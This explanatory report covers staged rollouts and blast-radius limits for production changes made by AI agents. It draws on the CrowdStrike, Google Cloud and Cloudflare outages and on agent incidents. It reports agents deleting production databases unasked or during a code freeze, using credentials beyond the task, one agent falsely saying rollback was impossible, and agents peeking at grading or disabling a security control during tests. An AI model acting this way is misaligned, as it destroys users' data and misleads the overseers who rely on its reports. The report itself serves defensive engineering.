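# Staged rollouts and blast-radius limits for changes made by AI agents

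## What a staged rollout is, and how AI agents change production systems

A staged rollout changes a live computer system a little at a time. Operators apply a new version or setting to a small part of the system, watch that part for trouble, and extend the change to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Changes are a leading cause of failures. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google releases software, attributes most of the company's incidents to new programs or new configuration. A faulty change that skips the stages can fail everywhere at once, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did on Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

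An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Some agents already work in production, the live systems and data that users depend on. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found such agents at several operators, though every report came from the operator that had built the agent. The damage from one mistaken action can spread as far as the agent's access allows. The blast radius of a change is the share of users, machines or data it can harm if it is faulty.

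### One change, from the edit to the whole fleet

Suppose an online shop runs its checkout service on 1,000 machines. Together they form a fleet, the set of all machines or service instances that run the same software or take the same configuration. When a customer pays, the checkout service sends a request to a payment service and waits up to two seconds for a response, a limit called the timeout. An engineer, or an agent told to speed up the page, cuts the timeout to 200 milliseconds. At busy hours, a fifth of payment responses take longer than that, so a fifth of purchases made then will fail.

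The first safeguard is a dry run, a mode in which a tool reports what an action would change without making the change. Here the report would list a change to one setting on 1,000 machines. It would not show the failed purchases, because those depend on how fast the payment service responds.

The change next goes to the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, which real users do not depend on. The shop's staging copy has almost no traffic, the payment service responds in 50 milliseconds, and the new timeout passes every test. Better testing would catch more defects, but Google assumes that some will always reach production, because test environments never match production exactly and tests do not cover every case.

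So the shop gives the new timeout to a canary, the small first part of production that receives a change while the rest keeps the old version. Suppose the canary is 50 machines. The change runs there for a set bake time, the minimum time between one step of the rollout and the next. Then comes the promotion gate, the check that determines whether to extend, hold or withdraw the change. One purchase in five is failing on the 50 machines and almost none on the other 950, so the shop performs a rollback, which returns the 50 machines to their previous configuration. If the canary had run only at night, when nobody was shopping, it would have shown no errors. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* therefore ask teams to include usage figures in the check, so that they don't mistake a lack of traffic for a healthy change.

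The shop tries again with a timeout of one second, and this time the canary looks fine. The change then goes out in waves, each to another group of machines. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends waves of increasing size, with each wave starting on a single server, container or cell. A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a fixed share of its users. If the shop had ten cells with a tenth of its customers in each, a fault that spread from machine to machine would still stay within one cell. Some companies call a wave a "ring"; at Microsoft, ring 0 is the team that develops the service.

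According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, a change to its Azure cloud goes from shared staging environments to two canary regions, which are full data-centre regions with some invited customers. It then goes through a pilot phase on a wider variety of hardware before spreading to more and more regions, reaching each region before the partner region that holds its backup copies. Central policies set how long the change must run at each stage (the "bake time"), and developers cannot shorten it. These waits expose the change to different kinds of load, such as office workers logging on in the morning and gamers in the evening.

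The software that sends the timeout to the machines belongs to the control plane, the part of a system that changes settings and resources, as opposed to the part that serves users. If the payment service slowed down so much that the shop needed a longer timeout everywhere within a minute, an engineer could use break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips the normal checks and leaves a record for later review.

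### A rough model of harm

The value of each safeguard is easier to see with a simple product:

**harm ≈ share of the fleet reached × damage per unit × time to find and undo the fault**

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 payment requests a minute, the bad timeout makes a fifth of them fail, and the staff need 30 minutes to notice and reverse it. If the change went everywhere at once, the shop would lose 10,000 × 0.2 × 30 = 60,000 requests. If it went only to a canary handling 5% of traffic, the shop would lose 3,000. Google gives an example with the same rates, in which a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, making the overall error rate 1%. If monitoring also compared the canary with the other machines and triggered a rollback after five minutes, the loss would fall to 500 requests. A full rollout reversed after the same five minutes would lose 10,000.

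The factors affect each other. An overall error rate of 1% is hard to see on a graph of the whole service, so a team that adds a canary but keeps its old dashboards may take longer to notice the fault. Google's solution is to plot errors separately for each version.

The model also assumes that load is even and that the harm stops when the old setting returns. A rollback doesn't restore a deleted customer record, so a quick response prevents much less harm in that case. The share reached can also be far larger than the share of machines changed. A command that touches one machine has a blast radius of 100% if that machine holds the database every customer uses.

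### The routes by which an agent can make a change

The shop's timeout went through every stage because the edit entered the system at the right door. There are others.

| Route | How an agent would change the timeout | Usual path to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Edits the number in the program's source code | Review, tests and staging, then waves |
| Infrastructure as code | Edits a file that describes servers and networks | Often a dry run and a review, then at once to everything the file covers |
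| Configuration push | Sends the new value to running software, with no new program code | Waves at some companies; everywhere within seconds at others |
| Command line or web console | Types a command, or clicks through a settings page | At once |
| Direct call to a live interface | Runs a program that sends the new value straight to the service | At once |

Companies differ most in how they roll out configuration changes, some of which, such as an edit to a timeout, look too small to stage. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, software releases had to pass several gates, starting with employees and then free customers, while a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds (*Code Orange*, 2025). After two outages that began with configuration changes, Cloudflare decided to put them through the same gates. Azure already staged both software and configuration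 because, as Microsoft points out, a new setting can trigger an unnoticed bug in the code.

Infrastructure as code also calls for some caution, because it looks like the normal release pipeline but does not stage changes by default. The agent edits a text file, which a colleague can review. A tool such as Terraform then compares the file with the existing servers, draws up a plan and carries it out. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Terraform runs all independent steps in parallel. The change goes out in waves only if the team has split its infrastructure into parts and applies the file to one part at a time.

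A small edit can also cause a large action. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, describes a developer who wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent repeatedly edited the Terraform description of the user pool, which stores customer accounts, in ways that caused, or would have caused, Terraform to delete the pool and create a new one. The developer reported that existing user data was gone and that a later Terraform plan would have deleted the pool again.

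In the cloud, infrastructure files, command lines, consoles and programs all make changes by calling the same provider interface. A canary protects only against changes that go through the canary. If an agent can submit code to a pipeline with a canary but also has a password for the cloud account, its blast radius includes everything the password allows it to change.

### How well agents handle these routes

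*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of four prototype agents. The researchers built or adapted the agents and had each one create virtual machines (rented computers) in Azure, update them and report on their state. One agent wrote Python programs with the provider's software development kit, a library of ready-made calls. The other three used the command line, Terraform and the web console, respectively. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of steps.

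| Agent | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development kit | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web console | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The command line was quickest for creating machines. The console agent got lost in long sequences of clicks but read the state of existing machines almost perfectly, since the web pages display it. Terraform did badly at monitoring because its files describe what should exist and contain little about how it is running.

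Two of the three update jobs left the machine running. The third, a switch to a cheaper type that Azure may reclaim, required the agent to destroy the machine and rebuild it. Three agents failed this job when they tried to save the old machine's disk image. The Terraform agent did better because it only had to change one attribute, and Terraform handled the teardown. The same automation made the user pool easy to delete.

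These results cover eleven jobs and are now dated, since the prototypes ran on GPT-4-generation models. Newer tests cover each route separately, with different tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank the routes.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on 186 Terraform tasks, checking whether each file was valid, produced a workable plan and met a written policy. GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% on the first try with no help. The older GPT-4o passed 41.4% under the same conditions, 70.4% when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it also saw the checkers' error messages and had up to three more tries. Adding the policy text raised its pass rate to 93%, which means many of the remaining failures came from rules the model hadn't been given.

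AI agents still find web consoles hard to operate. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 tasks in Alibaba Cloud's real console, most of them chosen because they often failed. The best general model completed 65%. Gaps in the test set-up caused the largest group of failures. The agents' own errors included wrong parameters, reversed operations and stopping before the final confirmation.

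*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, giving 18 combinations of agent software and model full administrator rights on test machines for 12 repair and installation tasks. The best, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, scored 89.2% on average and completed the task perfectly in 28 of 36 attempts. Across all the agents, 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again passed, compared with 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, though the cleanup figure is based on only two tasks. A promotion gate that checks only whether the service is up would let much of this unfinished work through.

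A review of those trials flagged only 27 of 16,511 commands as dangerous, and 22 of the 27 were attempts to look at the grading. The other five included deleting live database copies and removing a security control on seven machines to get around a single faulty rule. The review was incomplete, so it may have missed other dangerous commands.

### Whether agents need tighter limits than other tools

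The case for tighter limits on AI agents rests on the speed and volume of their changes. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue in *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on using AI to run large services, that an agent's failure can reach further and spread faster than a human operator's. They also describe organisations that aim to produce up to four times as much code, which is more than human reviewers can keep up with. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) likewise links the need for safeguards to the faster pace of development with AI. If the share of bad changes stays the same and the number of changes quadruples, the number of faults also quadruples, and the queue behind each canary creates pressure to shorten bake times.

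Agents also misread tasks. A user who asks for the cheaper machine type may assume the machine will keep running. Yang and colleagues want agents to warn users of such side effects before acting.

Limits on each agent are less effective when several agents make the same mistake. Ten copies of one model, each confined to its own cell, could all make the same wrong edit at about the same time and break all ten cells without any copy exceeding its limit. None of these tests measured that directly. But Gao and colleagues found missed cleanup in all 18 of their combinations, which used models from nine companies, so even a mix of models may not give independent errors. Agents can also work against each other. Li and colleagues describe one agent trying to delete a machine while another tries to replace it. The first keeps retrying until it has deleted the replacement.

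It is disputed whether any of this sets agents apart from ordinary scripts, which also work at machine speed and repeat their errors on every machine they can reach. Amazon argued that any tool could have caused one of its own outages. Google's engineers draw on both positions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to have their own rate limits, identities separate from their developers', and a dry-run mode in every interface they use. But the control layer that takes a data centre out of service checks for spare capacity in the same way whether an agent or a person makes the request. The shop could also combine the two approaches for changes to its timeout. Every change would pass through the same gate, whoever made it, but agents would have a lower hourly cap until the shop had a record of how often their changes go wrong.

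## What the CrowdStrike update and later global configuration pushes showed

Three large outages, at CrowdStrike in July 2024, Google Cloud in June 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025, began when faulty data went out to a whole fleet without a staged rollout. None of the companies blamed an AI agent. The cases still matter for setting limits on agents, because all three companies already released new software in stages but the faulty data went out by another route.

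### How one file crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on customers' machines to look for signs of attack. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it watch the whole machine and load early in start-up, before most malware. But Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code in the kernel cannot fail and restart like an ordinary program. A serious fault in the driver therefore stops the whole machine.

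CrowdStrike updated its sensors in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor software, and between versions it sent out small data files with patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike called these files "Rapid Response Content" and classed them as configuration data, not code.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which included a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to each other. A template is a fixed set of fields that the company's engineers fill in with patterns when they learn of a new kind of attack. This template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

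Nobody noticed that the value for field 21 was missing, because neither the tests nor the early releases needed it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to fetch the missing value. A stress test on March 5 also passed. CrowdStrike released the first set of patterns for the template that day and three more in April, again with wildcards in field 21, and all four worked.

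On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the file against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so the file passed. The next time Windows notified the sensor on a customer's machine of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory as the address of a piece of text. The address passed the code's check that it wasn't empty, but it pointed to memory that the driver could not read, and Windows crashed.

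CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the company's trust in the new file to the March stress test, the Content Validator, and the success of the earlier releases. None of these three seemingly separate pieces of evidence came from a sensor that had read field 21. An agent can easily produce similar evidence, for instance by writing a change and its tests from the same mistaken description of the system.

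### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Windows machines running sensor version 7.11 or later could receive it if they were online during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to companies that run critical services. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services.

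The withdrawal protected machines that came online later. It did little for those that had already crashed, because the sensor saves these files to disk and its driver loads early in start-up. A crashed machine restarted, loaded the driver, read the same file and crashed again, often before it could download a corrected one. Foley (2024), in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, described machines stuck in this loop and expected the clean-up to take weeks or even months. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand, and later a recovery tool. It also had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). By July 29, ten days after the crash, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

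CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which limited how many machines received it but not how long each one stayed broken. When a change stops a machine from starting, recovery takes as long as reaching and repairing that machine, however quickly the operator withdraws the change.

### Staged code and unstaged content

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers. Customers could also choose, for each part of their fleet, whether to run the latest version or either of the two before it. CrowdStrike did not release content files in stages, and customers could not choose which version of them to run. A customer that kept its most important machines two sensor versions behind still received the July 19 file on all of them if that version was 7.11 or later.

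Certification had the same gap. CrowdStrike puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's hardware-compatibility tests with the content files current at the time, so the tests do not cover that version running with files released later.

The sixth and last finding of CrowdStrike's analysis was that each new set of patterns should go out in a staged rollout. The company changed its release system so that a new set now goes to a canary and then to successively wider rings, with a bake time after each step. Customers can also choose where and when they receive content updates.

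The other remedies dealt with the bug more directly. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made its build tools check that number, and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new set of patterns, instead of only the first set for each template. Several of these fixes would each have prevented this crash, but only the staged rollout would also limit a crash from an unforeseen cause.

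### What a 1% first wave would have changed

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, and the crashes had stopped the rollout there. Then 85,000 machines would have failed, and about 8.4 million would have kept working. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- **The first wave resembled the rest.** If it had contained only machines with older sensors, for example, none would have crashed and the file would have gone on to everyone.
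- **The crashes came before the second wave.** This is likely, since the fault appeared at the next named-pipe notification.
- **CrowdStrike noticed them.** A machine stuck in a restart loop may be unable to send an error report, so the promotion gate would have had to treat silence as a failure.
- **The rollout stopped in time.** If a second wave of 10% had already gone out, the total would have been 935,000.

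The third assumption is the weakest. The number of connected CrowdStrike sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. If every machine in a 1% canary had gone offline, the drop would have been about the size of that normal variation, so CrowdStrike would have had to count the canary machines separately to notice it.

A stop button would have been much less useful without a canary. On average, about 109,000 machines a minute received the file and failed, so the rollout passed 1% of its eventual damage, or 85,000 machines, in under a minute. That is still a great many machines to repair by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to its own staff, as it did with new sensor versions, the file might not have crashed any customer's machine.

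### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region, which ought to keep a fault in one region from affecting another. But every regional copy reads policy data that Google replicates around the world almost instantly.

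Google's incident report, republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a new quota check. Google had added the check on May 29 and released it region by region. The rollout did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during those weeks. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide.

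Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had also built an off switch for the new check, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central-1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

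Google named two missing safeguards. One was a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. The other was gradual replication of policy data, with enough time between steps to detect a problem. Google promised to introduce this even for data that the business wants everywhere at once. Gradual replication is the more general remedy, because a flag would have caught the fault only if a policy with blank fields had turned up while Google was still switching the check on. Once the check was on everywhere, a bad policy could still have crashed every region.

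The outage also took down Google's public status service, so the first notice to customers came about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that as well. A promotion gate has the same weakness if its measurements depend on the system the change may break.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare scores requests passing through its network by how likely they are to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request it considers. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its entire network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

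Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query that generated the file then began reading a second set of tables and returning duplicate features. The software that read the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the software stopped with an error instead of rejecting the file. Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, found that errors spread within minutes to many of the services that depend on Cloudflare.

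Engineers were changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly as good and bad files alternated, until every part had been updated and every file was bad. Staff mistook the pattern for an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, hosted entirely outside its own network, went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

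Staging the database change did not help, because the database's output still went everywhere at once. The database would have passed a health check while the errors occurred in another system, so a promotion gate would have had to check that system. An agent with permission to edit a database could cause the same problem, and a dry run would not reveal it.

Of the three outages, this one most resembles the work of an unattended agent. An automated job wrote and published the faulty file, and would have repeated this every five minutes until someone stopped it.

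| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A file of attack patterns | A quota policy with blank fields | A feature file with duplicate entries |
| How fast it spread | To 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | To every region within seconds | To the whole network, with a new file every five minutes |
| What the company already staged | New sensor versions | New Service Control code | New software, and the database change behind the file |
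| Missing gate | A canary and waves for content files | A feature flag, and gradual replication of policy data | A check and gradual release between the query and the network |
| Recovery | About 99% of sensors within ten days | From about 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, depending on the region | About three hours for most traffic |

In the first two cases, the faulty code had already passed a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's had been on customers' machines for 142 days and Google's had been in place for 14 days, and neither caused trouble until data arrived that triggered the fault. A longer bake time would not necessarily have helped, because it tests a program only with the data the program receives during that period. Each new data file therefore needs its own canary.

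### Snapstone

On the day of the outage, Cloudflare listed four remedies, including more switches for turning features off worldwide and treating its own configuration files as warily as files from users. The list did not include releasing configuration changes gradually. That became the company's top priority in December, after another instant configuration change caused a second outage on the 5th. Cloudflare then built a system called Snapstone to do it.

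A team first defines what Snapstone should treat as one unit of configuration, which can be a data file like the one in November or a single control flag. Snapstone then packages each change to that unit and rolls it out in stages with automatic rollback, as with a new software version. Each team already had to define in advance how a software rollout should proceed, which measurements meant success or failure, and what to do if it failed. Teams could do the same for configuration, but it took each team a lot of work, and many changes went out without it.

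Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had finished the programme. It expects that if the November fault happened again, the system would detect it after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic, and servers would reject the unreadable file and keep using the old one. Cloudflare's prediction is plausible because the November file broke the software as soon as it was loaded, and a canary is good at catching immediate faults.

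Snapstone's coverage depends partly on people recognizing which kinds of configuration are risky. Cloudflare now gradually releases configuration for the products that handle customer traffic, but it says this applies to internal changes "in most cases". When someone identifies another risky kind of configuration, a team can add it to Snapstone. The feature file would have been easy to overlook before November because its size had never varied.

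Snapstone is for Cloudflare's internal changes, and Cloudflare wrote in December 2025 that a change a customer makes to its own settings spreads worldwide in seconds. A company that lets an agent edit its Cloudflare settings should therefore not count on Snapstone to stage those edits. It could, for example, have the agent change the settings of one minor website first.

Cloudflare also uses AI agents to check every proposed code change against a company rulebook and send possible violations to a person for review. One rule bans the programming shortcut that turned an oversized file into a crash, and Cloudflare believes the rule would have blocked the faulty code in November.

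### The rules that followed

The CrowdStrike failure led to two sets of rules on gradual deployment, one from governments and one from Microsoft. The government guide is *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). Under the guide, software makers should put all changes, explicitly including configuration changes, through five phases: planning, testing, use by their own staff, a canary and a gradual rollout. They should also be able to stop the rollout in an emergency and should give customers some control over when they receive updates.

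The agencies were concerned that customers might have concluded from July 2024 that they should stay a version or two behind. Old versions can lack important security fixes, and attackers can study a new fix to find the weakness it repairs. The guide therefore asks software makers to earn customers' trust with safer rollouts.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) referred to the CrowdStrike outage when it introduced the guide, which is voluntary. The guide leaves each maker to decide the size of the canary and the length of the waits, according to its own and its customers' tolerance for risk. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google all contributed to it. Less than eight months later, Google had an outage caused by policy data that had not been rolled out in phases, so a company could support phased rollouts without having found every route its changes could take.

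Microsoft had more leverage, because security companies want to work closely with Windows. It runs a membership programme for them, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that version 3.0 of the programme requires members to release updates to their security products gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test how they would respond to an incident. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, said that the rings guard against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment*. CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it had met all the new standards. Microsoft's page about the initiative still listed the gradual deployment requirement in 2026.

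Customers can't easily tell how strict the requirement is, because Microsoft has members sign a non-disclosure agreement and its public descriptions give no wave sizes or waiting times. Some vendors publish their own accounts. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* describes the company's deployment practices to show that it complies, and ThreatDown commits to "staggered and phased releases". Customers reading these accounts should check whether they cover content files as well as new program versions, since in July 2024 CrowdStrike staged its sensor releases but not its content files.

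Microsoft is also trying to reduce the damage that a bad update does to each machine. It is building a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel, so that a crash in one need not stop the whole computer. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (November 2025) reported that the move was under way. A new feature, quick machine recovery, lets Microsoft send a repair to machines that can no longer start. It is on by default in Windows 11 Home, but administrators have to turn it on in the Pro and Enterprise editions used by businesses, which suffered most in 2024.

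Microsoft's rules apply only to security products for Windows. The government guide is mainly for companies that ship software to others, though the agencies note that many of its phases also suit internal IT teams in modified form. A company whose agents change its own systems therefore has to set its own rules. It can start by listing every file, table and setting an agent can write to, how many machines read each one, and how soon after a change they read it.

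## What AI agents with production access have broken

The best-documented failures of AI agents in production are deletions. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and by July 2026 agents had deleted at least three more belonging to other small companies and developers. Amazon had outages in December 2025 and March 2026, but the role of AI tools in them is disputed. None of these incidents involved a worldwide push like CrowdStrike's.

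### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody makes changes. According to his posts, quoted in The Stack, the agent deleted the entire production database anyway.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). It was possible because Replit did not yet automatically separate development and production databases. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so nothing enforced it.

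The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a later post, which LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked. A more trusting user might have given up on data that was still there.

Lemkin also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it answered in part that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation can be as wrong as the agent's statement about the rollback. After the deletion, Replit began separating development from production databases, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

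### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with a cloud host called Railway. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging. The agent encountered mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database.

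*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), describes an agent deleting a production database with a single call to Railway that took nine seconds. Railway supports much of this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the call and adds that the agent found the access token in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

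The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain, because the only evidence is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs quotes the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That guess would explain the command, but the agent could have issued the same command without ever considering what the deletion would affect.

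At first the loss seemed permanent. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and he spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and told Crane so on April 27. Early reports therefore overstate the lasting damage, but for about three days car rental businesses had to do by hand what the software normally did.

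### Two more deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using the agent Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a plan to do this in stages. He would move the existing pages, then the domain settings, then put a new version on a subdomain, and finally make the switch. But he wanted the new site to share infrastructure with the course platform, to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude advised against this.

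A setup mistake on a new laptop then left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Terraform removed the course platform's network, services and database, along with its recovery snapshots. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he told readers he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. The staged plan covered a different site, the one he was moving.

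A similar accident happened in July 2026 to a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the developer's Reddit post about it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The comparison may need a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

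The tool emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated files. Two tables disappeared altogether because the files didn't mention them. Backups and other copies held most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site. A team that lets agents run "read-only" commands without approval could easily have allowed this one, because "diff" sounds like a dry run, but the address the agent supplied made it dangerous.

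Evidence for later cases is thinner. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cited a Swedish newspaper's sources, who claimed that an agent had erased the finished season of a competition show. The backup had failed, so the makers had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The "production server" held television footage and was not a live service. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's own files in 103 seconds.

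### Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers what they are spending, failed in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The sources said Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire reported their account alongside Amazon's. Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* notes that, according to the same sources, Kiro had an operator's permissions and the engineers had skipped the normally required approval from a second person.

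Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. In these statements, collected in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

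The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another AI assistant. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The size of the blast radius depends on whether it is measured in regions or in customers. Amazon described the outage as affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objects that Kiro took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's mainland China operation, which is separate from the rest of AWS. If that is correct, the outage affected about 3% of regions but all the Chinese customers who relied on the service.

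### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst lasted about six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. At the time, Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment". More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

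The dispute is over a briefing note for an Amazon staff meeting on March 10. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that the meeting would be a "deep dive" into the problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, which had seen both versions, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting (Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies.

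Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say whether this was the six-hour outage. It conceded that its systems had let the engineer's error "have broader impact than it should have".

The note and Amazon's reply may both be accurate, because the note described incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply was about a single week. A "Gen-AI assisted change" can also be one that a person typed on an AI tool's advice, which is not AI-written code. Amazon has not published the note or a list of the earlier incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many involved AI.

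If Amazon's account is right, a person made the change, so tighter permissions for the AI tool would have made no difference. Any barrier would have had to apply to the engineer as well.

### Which barriers were missing, and whether a canary would have helped

| Incident | Separate environments | Narrow credentials | Waves | Review before the change | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Missing | Missing | No use: one database | Missing: the freeze was only an instruction | Worked, although the agent said it would not |
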